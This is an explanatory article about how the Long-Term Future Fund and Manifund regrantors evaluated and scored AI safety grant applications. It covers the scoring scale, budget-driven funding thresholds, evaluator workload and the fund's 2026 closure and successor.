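# How the Long-Term Future Fund and AI safety regrantors decide which grants to make

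## The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the grants they make

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants from 2017 until August 2026, mostly for work on the safety of artificial intelligence. Members of the public and a few large donors supplied the money, and a committee of fund managers, most of whom had other jobs, came to choose who received it. The fund belonged to EA Funds, a family of donation funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Manifund, a website that Austin Chen founded in 2023, funds much the same work. It passes donors' money to individuals called regrantors, who each decide alone which grants to make and publish their reasons.

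AI safety here means work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing great harm, at worst human extinction. Alignment research is the branch that looks for ways to make these systems pursue the goals people intend. The LTFF's official remit also covered other threats to future generations, such as engineered pandemics, but in its last years the fund mostly funded AI safety work.

When EA Funds launched the fund's successor, it counted more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Spending weeks of expert time on each grant of that size would be impractical, which explains much of the procedure.

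### What the money buys

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly pays for people's time. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an argument for supporting the fund, estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of career changes and independent research. A typical recipient might be a graduate who wants a stipend for some months of research, or a researcher who wants to start a group.

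Linch and calebp (2023) listed some grants they were proud of in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal for donations to the LTFF and a sister fund. Daniel Filan received $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast about AI risk. A retreat for the winners of a research contest cost $72,000. David Krueger's new research group at the University of Cambridge received $200,000 for computing and stipends, and $316,000 went to SERI MATS, an eight-week program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors.

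Some grants are the first money a new organisation receives. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, and that many large institutions do not make grants that small.

### Why the benefit is hard to measure

A year's stipend may produce a researcher whose useful work comes five years later. The final aim is to lower the chance of catastrophe, and no one can measure whether a grant has done that. Linch and calebp conceded that grantmaking "often has very poor feedback loops", and they thought the problem was worst for funders concerned with the long-term future.

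The value of a grant can be hard to judge even when the project has a public product. The LTFF gave $200,000 to Manifold Markets, whose three founders were building a website where people bet play money on future events. In EA Funds' payout report *April 2023* (2023), which lists grants and the reasons for them, a fund manager praised the team's software skills and listed several ways the site might improve the future. According to an addendum from that June, the same manager had "grown more confused about the total impact or value of this grant".

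Applicants also have a strong incentive to present themselves well. Lightcone Commons, a newer funding platform, warns that there are few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants can't game.

Funders in this field handle the uncertainty by thinking in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, someone asks for $50,000 to spend a year learning alignment research. A fund manager guesses that the year has a one in ten chance of starting a career worth $1 million to the field, and will otherwise achieve nothing. The expected value is $100,000, twice the cost.

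The manager then has to consider the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the grant. If there is an even chance that another funder would have paid for the same year, only half the benefit, or $50,000, can be credited to the grant, and it breaks even. (If the other funder would have paid, the grant also frees that funder's $50,000 for something else, which makes the credit even harder to assign.) A short calculation like this, built from a few guessed quantities, is called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on those guesses. If the chance were one in twenty instead of one in ten, the grant would return half of what it cost, and a reader could not tell from an application form which of the two probabilities was right.

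It is no easier to know what would have happened without a grant after it has been made. In a fundraising appeal, Linch and calebp conceded that each grant they had chosen to advertise had a "fairly high probability" of finding money elsewhere in some form.

Donors also care about marginal value, meaning the good that the next dollar would do rather than the average good done by each dollar so far. An excellent organisation with two years of reserves may have little use for another $50,000. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a guide from an LTFF spinoff, therefore draws attention to what additional money would achieve, not only to how cost-effective the existing work is.

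The same guide describes hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail, because the rare success could be worth more than all the failures cost. A niche policy proposal, for example, may go unnoticed or change what national governments do. Venture capital firms invest on this principle. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, and "the occasional home run" to make up for the rest.

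This makes a funder very hard to judge. If one grant in a hundred is a hit, a fund that makes twenty grants a year will take five years, on average, to make its first hit. Good managers are then nearly as likely as poor ones to have a long run of failures.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a possible example of such a hit. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which won a $160 million grant. Manifund estimates that if its stake had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. Because this estimate depends on how much a later funder gave, it is decent evidence that the regrantors spotted something promising early, but much weaker evidence that the research has made AI safer.

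### From one manager to a committee

The fund began as a service for donors who would rather delegate. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (February 2017) explained that donors who hoped to do more good than they would by giving to the standard recommended charities had to work out which cause mattered most, which interventions worked, and which charity still lacked money. Few donors had time for this research, so specialists could do it for them.

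CEA opened four funds. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the large foundation Open Philanthropy, was the sole manager of the "long-run future" fund and also ran a second one. All the managers came from Open Philanthropy or from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. CEA saw this as a safeguard because, at worst, a donation would add to what Open Philanthropy was already spending in the area.

The Long-Term Future Fund was slow to start making grants. The EA Newsletter (2017) reported the first grant in May, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic researchers. It was still the only one by 15 December, according to *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, and some donors shared the concerns in that title.

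Five years later, anyone could apply, and around five fund managers and several guests read the applications. The LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022, roughly a third of its all-time total, and Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of its funding that year.

Funding became scarce after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The collapse ended the FTX Future Fund, which had aimed to give away between $100 million and more than $1 billion a year. Other organisations with similar aims suddenly had budget shortfalls, just as falling technology shares and cryptocurrencies left individual donors with less to give.

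Open Philanthropy and EA Funds also decided to separate at this time. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary offer to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Asya Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, agreed to step down as the LTFF's chair. EA Funds hoped that the separation would, among other things, make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy in public.

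In August 2023, Linch and calebp put the ideal rate of LTFF grantmaking at $1 million a month. Including a share of running costs, that came to $6.2 million over six months. They expected about $700,000 from donors, which the matching offer would turn into $2.1 million, leaving them $4.1 million short. Within about two weeks of the appeal, the fund had about $3.3 million, including matching.

### Manifund's first year of regranting

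Manifund's program grew out of the same collapse. The FTX Future Fund had pioneered regranting and considered it the most promising of the models it tried. In May 2023, an anonymous donor who had liked the fund's regranting program offered about $1.5 million to revive it, according to Manifund's review of the year.

One argument for the program was speed. A regrantor who needs nobody's agreement can decide in days, and FTX's collapse had made waits elsewhere especially long. Regrantors could also use their own contacts to find projects that would never reach a committee. Manifund announced the program in early July, and a week later Austin (2023) reported fifteen applications from would-be regrantors in *What we're funding (week 1)*.

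In 2023, Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects. Part of this went through impact certificates, an experiment in which investors buy shares in a charitable project and profit if it later wins a prize.

### A small fund in a growing field

By 2025 the LTFF was a minor funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the following figures for AI safety, as of 1 November 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and its 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general.

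| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not given | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not given | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not given | about $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M |
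| LTFF, then its successor | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |

The LTFF accounts for about 0.2% of the 2025 column. Its number of grants had fallen even more sharply than its spending. According to Manifund, the LTFF usually made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, totaling $5 million to $6 million annually.

The decline looks real, because the public grants database and EA Funds' own payout chart both show 20 grants totaling $1,156,340 for 2025. The database lists only 700 of the 820-odd grants made overall, so poor record-keeping could in principle have accounted for some of the decline.

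Meanwhile, new funders had entered the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026. It made almost all of them that year, and many were for a few thousand dollars or less. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, gave nothing in this field in 2025, but Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026.

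More funding may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that fortunes made in AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure covers every cause and assumed that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, worries that if AI companies lost most of their value, many of the field's donors would probably become poorer at the same time.

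### Why the managers closed the fund

EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, wrote EA Funds' explanation and stressed that other fund managers might disagree with parts of it.

The fund had started when few others gave money for AI safety, but that had changed. Parikh and the other managers had work that seemed more valuable to them than reading applications. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also doubted that the field's main shortage was hours of evaluation, and thought the ability to notice important ideas that others overlook and act on them quickly was scarcer. Parikh believed full-time grantmakers rarely develop this ability because they spend too little time on research or on building organisations.

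Most LTFF grants caused CEA no trouble, but many of those that most excited Parikh went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics. These grants took up disproportionate time and exposed CEA to legal and reputational risk. Parikh had begun to choose grants to suit what CEA could comfortably handle. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

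None of this required retiring the LTFF's name, since a new team could have taken it over. Parikh, who ran the fund, objected that its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and that strangers should not inherit a reputation they had not earned. This suggests that the record depended more on those people's judgement than on the scoring procedure, which a new team could have kept using.

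### The remaining money and the successor

About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's purpose. Most of that was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which uses a formula to combine the priorities of several evaluators. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that a bigger worry than fees was that evaluators in such a small field would often be judging friends and former colleagues. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants.

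The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the LTFF. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and go to individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time, and EA Funds plans to build a full-time team. The LTFF had instead chosen part-timers who spend most of their week on the kind of work they fund. EA Funds points to its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised far more money after a full-time leader took over. Parikh, who now advises the new fund, agrees that dedicated staff help with large numbers of small grants.

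EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge the new fund by its reports. On 1 November, Manifund could find no report and no grants from the fund in the public database. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, takes the change of people as seriously as Parikh did. It had relied on its own evaluation of the LTFF but decided that the evaluation could not apply to a new team with a different scope. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, and until then it lists the fund on its donation platform without recommending it.

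## How the Long-Term Future Fund scores and votes on an application

The Long-Term Future Fund decided most applications by average score. One fund manager, the principal investigator, studied the application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above its funding threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the fund's August 2023 fundraising post by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, describes this procedure.

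### From submission to payment

Suppose that a physicist with a new PhD applied in early 2023 for $40,000 to spend six months moving into alignment research. In a public question session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) estimated that someone with a well-developed plan would need one to four hours to complete an application, and thought that further polishing was unlikely to help.

The fund first turned away applications that clearly did not fit, such as requests from local recycling charities. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund received 825 applications over those eleven months. It rejected 153 at this first stage and approved 159 of the other 672, or about 24%.

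The chair assigned each remaining application to a principal investigator, a fund manager who read it closely and often interviewed the applicant or sent them questions. Some investigators also read the applicant's earlier work, contacted references or consulted outside experts.

Asya Bergal, who later chaired the fund, explained at the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session how to judge an applicant from another technical field, such as a physicist. Bergal considered academic credentials, references, and whether the applicant's earlier research was impressive by the standards of its own field. Bergal also relied a lot on the proposal and a conversation with the applicant, but did not expect any record in AI safety. If the physicist turned out to be very good, a small grant would in a sense have paid for a whole career of research, which mattered more than the results of the first six months.

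Bergal had turned down applicants with a specific project because they wanted to study something that seemed unimportant, or because their solution didn't address the real obstacle. Others had plans that would have been good only if carried out exceptionally well, but they had no record in the area and no reference whose judgment Bergal trusted.

The investigator then wrote a short assessment and entered a score. According to an answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the managers kept their evaluations in Google Docs and Airtable, an online database, and once they had approved a grant, Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of EA Funds, did the due diligence and sent the money.

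The ARM Fund, which works the same way, says its due diligence covers matters outside its managers' expertise, especially charity law. Almost all the applications its managers approve pass this check. If the same was true at the LTFF, the managers' vote in practice decided who got a grant. A successful physicist would have signed some paperwork and received the money. The LTFF rarely gave feedback to people it rejected, so an unsuccessful one would probably not have learned why.

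The procedure has continued after the LTFF's closure. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, some of the LTFF's managers plan to keep making grants part-time at the ARM Fund, which expects to set its own bar between 2.5 and 3. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund has also used the −5 to +5 scale, but its principal investigator asked a second manager for input before scoring, and then every manager without a conflict of interest voted. The managers mostly discussed only the applications whose average fell near 2.5.

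### What the score means

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored a grant 0 if they expected it to have no impact and below 0 if they expected it to do harm. The bar in 2020 was 2.5, so a manager could expect a project to do some good and still score it well below the bar.

Scores above zero are harder to interpret. In the Long-Term Future Fund post of August 2023, Zhang and Parikh wrote that managers generally tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the bar rather than track its expected cost-effectiveness. They also wrote that managers scored less precisely when an application was clearly above or below the bar.

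This sounds circular, because the bar is itself a score. In practice, managers seem to have asked whether the grant was a good enough use of the available money, and used the score to show how sure they were of the answer. So a 4 meant something like "clearly yes", not that the project would do twice as much good per dollar as a project with a 2.

This made sense for a busy committee, because an hour spent deciding between 4 and 4.5 would not have changed what the fund did. But nobody can use the scores to find the fund's best grants, since managers had no reason to separate excellent applications from good ones. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score for the donors' post, but according to the post, the ranking probably does not represent any individual manager's views very well. A manager at the 2020 session also cautioned that scores from different times were not directly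 comparable.

One manager said at the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session that most projects would have no positive influence on the long-term future, so it took significant evidence to show that a grant was worth much. This assumption also pushed scores down, because someone who reasons this way will give a low score to a plausible plan with little evidence, where another manager might give a middling one.

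### How averaging treats a divided committee

The rule matters most when managers disagree. The table below uses invented scores and two of the fund's actual bars, 2.5 from 2020 and 2.9 from August 2023. The last column shows the result of a simple majority vote if each manager voted for every project they scored above 2.5.

| Scores | Average | Bar of 2.5 | Bar of 2.9 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
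| 4.5, 2, 2 | 2.83 | passes | fails | fails |
| 5, 1, 1 | 2.33 | fails | fails | fails |
| 3, 3, −1 | 1.67 | fails | fails | passes |
| 5, 5, −1 | 3.00 | passes | passes | passes |

With a bar of 2.5, the fund would have paid for the project in the first row even though two of the three managers scored it below the bar. One respondent at the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session saw this as a strength, because an excited minority could get a grant approved as long as the others did not dislike it too much. They thought the mechanism was near-optimal and wondered whether the fund should lower the bar a bit further.

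One champion can raise a project's average only so far. With three scorers and a champion at 5, the other two must average more than 1.25 to clear a bar of 2.5, and more than 1.85 to clear 2.9. The project in the second row just misses the lower bar. With only two scorers, the champion has much more influence, because any score above 0 from the other manager clears a bar of 2.5. A project with one enthusiastic supporter therefore did best when few other managers chose to score it.

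A voter who strongly opposes a grant can influence the outcome more than one who strongly supports it. A score of 5 is 2.5 points above the lower bar, while a score of −5 is 7.5 points below it, so a single −5 offsets three 5s. Averaging helps an unusual project when some voters are indifferent to it, but does little for a project that one of them thinks is dangerous.

Capping scores at 5 creates a problem for a fund that hopes for rare, very large successes. Suppose three managers consider a request for $50,000. One expects it to produce $1 million of benefit, and the other two expect $25,000 each. The average of their estimates is $350,000, seven times the cost. But the first manager cannot score it higher than 5, and if the other two each give it a 1, the fund rejects it.

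That may be the right result, because when several people estimate the same quantity, the highest estimate is often the one with the largest error. A ceiling on scores limits the damage that one overexcited manager can do. In 2020, one manager still considered it an open question whether the Long-Term Future Fund should rely more on consensus or fund anything that excited at least one manager. This manager suggested that the fund could look for an answer by reviewing past grants on which the scores had differed widely.

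Averaging scores also reduces error most when the errors are independent. At the ARM Fund, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. If the investigator has misjudged an applicant in an interview, colleagues who rely on the write-up will probably make the same mistake, and their scores will add less information than independent scores would.

### Votes and discussion in 2019

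In its early years, the fund relied less on arithmetic to choose grants. It took applications in rounds, so the managers read them over the same few weeks and could compare them. *April 2019 grant recommendations* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) lists 23 grants worth $923,150, which the fund's members chose by "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion".

Each member entered votes and suggested amounts in a shared spreadsheet. Any member could veto a recommendation, but under the later rule a lone opponent could do so only by giving it a very low score. The member most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation. CEA then checked that the grant fitted its charitable purposes and was practical to make.

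The managers used the same spreadsheet to flag conflicts of interest. They noted when they had worked with an applicant, shared a home or been long-time friends, and their colleagues decided whether they should withdraw from the vote. Having worked with an applicant was not usually enough reason to withdraw. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan's independent research, and disclosed in the write-up that the two had founded a company together.

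Habryka (2020) published a first draft of a formal policy in *Request for Feedback* the following February, to supplement CEA's general policy. Under any policy, the manager who knows an applicant best may also be the most biased.

### Who looked at an application in 2023

By 2023, fund managers discussed applications much less than before. A manager at Zhang's question session said that about two or three evaluators typically rated each application. More did so when an application was close to the funding bar, or when a mistake would matter more because the grant was large or might do harm. Another manager wrote that, for the vast majority of grants, only one fund manager evaluated the application and the chair then did a sanity check.

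These answers are consistent if the chair counts as the second rater. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) confirms that, for most applications, the default was for one manager to investigate and the chair to look over the result. Averaging several opinions mattered mainly for contested cases.

When Bergal joined in June 2020, five managers handled about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year. After becoming chair in February 2021, Bergal replaced the rounds with rolling applications. Bergal still thought in 2023 that this was a large gain, because it brought in projects that other funders would have missed. But managers, who also had main jobs, could no longer set aside one busy stretch for each round and instead had a steady stream of applications with separate deadlines.

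The chair's work grew too. Bergal assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave second opinions. Bergal also spent more time on applications with newer investigators, and turnover meant there were often new managers. Bergal felt like someone "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members seldom talked to each other, and said the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

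Hiring more people did not easily solve this. Good candidates usually wanted to concentrate on their own work, and Bergal was not convinced they should do otherwise. Weaker evaluators sometimes rejected applications Bergal thought were very good, or missed reasons a grant would be bad. Bergal could not tell from a summary whether this had happened, so the only safe course was to read the whole application, which used up the time the new manager was supposed to save.

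### Hours and delays

The number of applications grew much faster than the staff. EA Funds reported an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, compared with 878 applications and 263 grants from March 2022 to March 2023.

The share of applications the fund approved nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. Zhang and Parikh thought applications had improved, and the fund also had a lower bar for part of that year than in 2020. The increase could also reflect less careful reading.

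Each application received roughly 3.4 hours of staff time, as estimated from the published figures. A manager at Zhang's session said the fund had around 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that makes 3,000 hours for the 878 applications.

A second estimate, based on managers' working hours, is lower. Bergal reported that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, though the fund asked for at least five. Five managers working 50 weeks a year would therefore work 750 to 2,500 hours in total, or roughly one to three hours per application. This leaves out guest managers and Parikh, who worked full-time for EA Funds.

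So evaluators probably spent between one and three and a half hours in total on an average application. This estimate is rough. The fund rejected many applications in minutes, which left more time for serious ones, but evaluators also spent some of their hours on fundraising and administration. One to three and a half hours would have been enough to read the physicist's application carefully, hold an interview, perhaps call a reference, and produce a short write-up.

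The LTFF's workload was heavy for the field, at 250 grants a year, or more than 160 per full-time equivalent. The same manager guessed that Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community building made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or about 50 each. But Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger, and larger grants usually justify more investigation.

For applicants, the strain mostly meant delays. The median response took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but Bergal gave the mean over the fund's whole history as 54 days, which implies that some people waited a very long time. The website had promised an answer within eight weeks. In comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone who had applied at the end of April said they had sent two emails over four months without a reply, and the fund apologized.

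The shortage of money made applicants wait longer. In the summer of 2023 the fund paused roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar, and at least one applicant had not heard about this. Managers spent time trying to place good applications with other funders, and they took longer over borderline cases because each rejection now meant losing a better project than before.

People at Zhang's session disagreed about how serious the delays were. One critic said that a funder that missed its own deadlines did not "have it together". Zhang largely agreed, but another member of the fund objected that other funders in the field drew similar complaints. A commenter with long experience in nonprofit fundraising guessed that even taking two months was faster than 80% of foundations.

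That comparison is fair to the fund but may not help its applicants much. A charity with reserves can wait two months for an answer, but someone deciding whether to turn down a job often cannot. The applicants who can wait don't necessarily have the best projects.

### Applicants whom nobody knew

The lack of time probably put applicants the committee didn't know at a disadvantage. In 2019 a manager explained one decision by saying that the plan had seemed good but that assessing the applicant would have taken a lot of work, and that this was probably why so many grants went to people the committee had already dealt with. A reader objected that vetting strangers should be a requirement of the job, and suggested that if the managers had no time for it, they could hide applicants' names and judge the proposals alone.

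Oliver Habryka replied that the committee did vet people it did not know, but had limited capacity to do so. Most of the proposed projects needed considerable skill, and checking that a stranger had it would take a manager at least five extra hours, and often ten, of interviewing and reviewing testimonials and earlier work. Without those checks, Habryka expected the average grant to do more harm than good, which was also an argument against judging proposals blind.

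Habryka estimated that vetting applicants in a round of about 100 would take another 250 to 500 hours, or five to ten hours for each of the roughly 50 he thought would pass a first filter. He said that few people with good judgment in this area could do that much work on top of a full-time job. The reader answered that two people working full-time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million well, and that if CEA could not find such people, perhaps the job did not pay enough.

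The fund probably lacked the staff, rather than the money, to spend more time on each application. In the year to March 2023, ten extra hours per application at an assumed $100 an hour would have cost about $880,000, a tenth of what the fund gave away. But the work would have required more than four additional full-time people, and the fund was struggling to recruit even part-time ones.

Four years after that exchange, a former manager made much the same complaint in a reply to Bergal, writing that managers relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so an applicant they knew was much more likely to get a grant. The former manager added that managers struggled to assess large budgets and unfamiliar ideas in the time they had, which favored individuals over ambitious new organizations, and wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time and less expertise.

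Bergal doubted that this would work. The disagreement depends on whether the fund was shorter of time or expertise. A less expert evaluator with a free week will do better than an expert with two hours if good decisions depend on finding facts about people, but the extra time may not help much if they depend on judging whether a research idea makes sense. There seem to be applications of both kinds. The physicist's case rests largely on references and past work, which a careful generalist could check, while a proposal for a new line of alignment theory needs an evaluator who understands the theory.

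SoGive, a group that advises donors, had tried a similar division of labor. Junior staff took notes and gave first opinions, more experienced staff interviewed the applicants, and the most senior people joined at key moments. Senior evaluators rarely revived an application that a junior evaluator wanted to reject. The fund replied that SoGive had dealt with about 26 applicants, compared with roughly 1,000 a year at the LTFF, and that its own trials of more junior managers had produced mixed results.

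### What the managers disagreed about

When one manager and the chair decide most applications, an applicant's chances depend partly on which manager receives theirs. This matters more the more the managers disagree. In 2023 they seldom discussed grants, so they had little opportunity to learn how much they disagreed, but several could name the subjects on which they expected to.

Zhang listed applications that combined a large potential benefit with a serious risk of harm, for instance because there were warning signs about the applicant or because the work was in a sensitive area. At the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, managers had given examples of what could go wrong. Clumsy contact with policymakers might make them less willing to listen to anyone else with similar concerns. If a large outreach project for high-school students went badly, parents would distrust a better one later.

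The fund was cautious about such projects because of the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders consider a harmful project, it goes ahead even if only the most optimistic of them approves it. One manager estimated in 2020 that this caution affected less than 10% of decisions, though a larger share of those in community building, biosecurity and policy.

Managers also differed over how much to trust their own understanding of a project. Managers taking the inside view use their own model of the problem to judge whether the plan would work. Those taking the outside view rely on evidence such as the applicant's past success or the opinion of respected researchers. Zhang described cases in which no manager could see how a project would matter, but the applicant had done useful work before or had strong endorsements. Some managers gave this evidence much more weight than others.

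The two views can conflict within one person. In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are formulas meant to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings while it pursues a goal. Habryka thought the research was very unlikely to solve the central problems of alignment. But Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, tackled hard problems early and published clear results for others to criticize. Other researchers whom Habryka trusted were also excited about the work itself. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he would probably have recommended less money, or none, without their endorsement.

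Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed about how to judge applicants who wanted to do independent research. One said at the fund's 2020 session that most people are less productive alone than in an organization with colleagues and mentors, and therefore set a somewhat higher bar for these applicants. Others thought that universities and companies reward the wrong kind of work, so a researcher might do better outside them. Many applicants wanted to work alone, so a manager's view on this question could affect many scores.

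According to Zhang, the fund's usual policy was to pay grantees about 70% of what they would otherwise earn, so a doctoral student who could make $200,000 at a technology company would receive $140,000, far more than universities normally pay. This would break academic custom and attract attention, but paying the normal academic rate would leave the student with less than another grantee whose work might be less useful. Some managers wanted to compare only cost and expected benefit, while others cared about treating grantees equally or thought that grantees and managers should make similar sacrifices.

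Several managers expected more disagreement about projects with an indirect route to impact, citing outreach, forecasting, some governance work and projects that try to improve people's reasoning. Such a project helps only if several steps all succeed, so small differences of opinion about each step multiply. If one manager gives each of five steps an 80% chance and another gives each 60%, the first puts the chance of success at 33% and the second at 8%, about a fourfold difference.

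## How the budget sets the funding threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund's funding threshold rose when money was short or good applications were plentiful, and fell when donations recovered. A proposal that scored 2.3 would have won a grant in the summer of 2022 but not a year later.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that pays for community building, was in the same position. In *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained*, hbesceli (2024) explained that whether the fund was short of money depended mainly on its reserves and the applications it received. It had enough money in November 2024 but reported a tighter budget in May 2025.

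### From a ranked list to a threshold

In August 2023 Caleb Parikh worked out which applications the Long-Term Future Fund could pay for at different budgets. As a rule for finding the threshold, the method has four steps:

1. Sort the past six months' applications by average score, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding each application's cost to a running total.
3. Stop when the next grant would take the total over the budget.
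4. Read off the score at that point.

Here it is with six invented applications.

| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 3.6 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| C | 3.1 | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| D | 2.7 | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| E | 2.4 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| F | 1.8 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

With $200,000, the fund can pay for A, B and C, so the bar lies between 2.7 and 3.1. With $300,000, it can add D and E, and the bar drops to between 1.8 and 2.4.

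Suppose a seventh application arrives with a score of 3.3 and a cost of $80,000, while the budget stays at $300,000. The running total reaches $270,000 after C, so D no longer fits. The threshold rises back above 2.7, and D and E lose their grants although neither application has changed.

A fund with rolling applications can't rank all of them before it decides which to fund. It has to guess what threshold will lead it to spend its budget over the coming months, and if it sets the threshold too low, it runs out of money too early.

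Sorting by score alone makes sense only because the principal investigator already takes cost into account when scoring. An applicant can therefore reach the funding threshold by asking for less, since a 20% cut in cost raises the benefit per dollar by 25%. The fund said in late 2023 that it fairly regularly made counter-offers for smaller amounts, though applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive.

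Parikh's ranking of real applications gave roughly these results:

| Budget for six months | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Between $1M and $5M | 2.9 |
| $5M | 2.5 |
| $7.5M | 2.0 |
| $10M | below 2.0 |

The Long-Term Future Fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months when its bar was 2.0, because it received fewer good applications then. The figures are also least reliable far from the current bar, where managers scored applications less carefully.

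The fund would not have followed the table at very small or very large budgets. With $100,000, many managers would probably have quit, and the rest would have spent their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the fund might have looked for better projects instead of lowering the bar further. It would not have funded projects it expected to do harm at any budget. But a bar close to zero would have risked funding harmful projects by mistake, because one manager usually gave a low positive score to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote that manager.

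### The recorded values

| Date | Threshold | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.5 | |
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Money was plentiful |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | The field had less money after FTX collapsed |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | The fund's own reserves were low |
| June 2024 | about 2.5 | Donations had recovered |

The last value is an inference. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* that the bar had peaked around September 2023 and since returned to about its early-2023 level. They gave no number for the peak, which may have been higher than 2.9.

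The fund's own budget did not set all of these values directly. In 2021 and 2022, according to Zhang, the fund tried to share a bar with other funders, which in practice meant matching Open Philanthropy's. After FTX collapsed, Asya Bergal, then the chair, estimated a new bar from the money and funding gaps across the whole field. EA Funds (2023) then used this bar to work out the $1 million a month that it asked donors to support.

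By the summer of 2023, the fund's bank balance had become the limit on its grantmaking. The fund had about $993,000 on 3 July, after spending about $1 million a month that spring.

A single bar for every subject also became less useful as the field grew. By 2024 the fund had set a higher bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Zhang and colleagues explained that other funders and employers now supported this work and the fund wanted to encourage research on other problems.

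The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (November 2024) described applications close to the funding threshold but did not give the threshold's value. The fund closed in August 2026 and no longer has a threshold.

### What a higher threshold excluded

Bergal calculated that the bar of 2.5 would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming its scores were consistent over time. That assumption is doubtful because managers scored applications against the current bar, so an equally good application might have received a different score once the bar moved.

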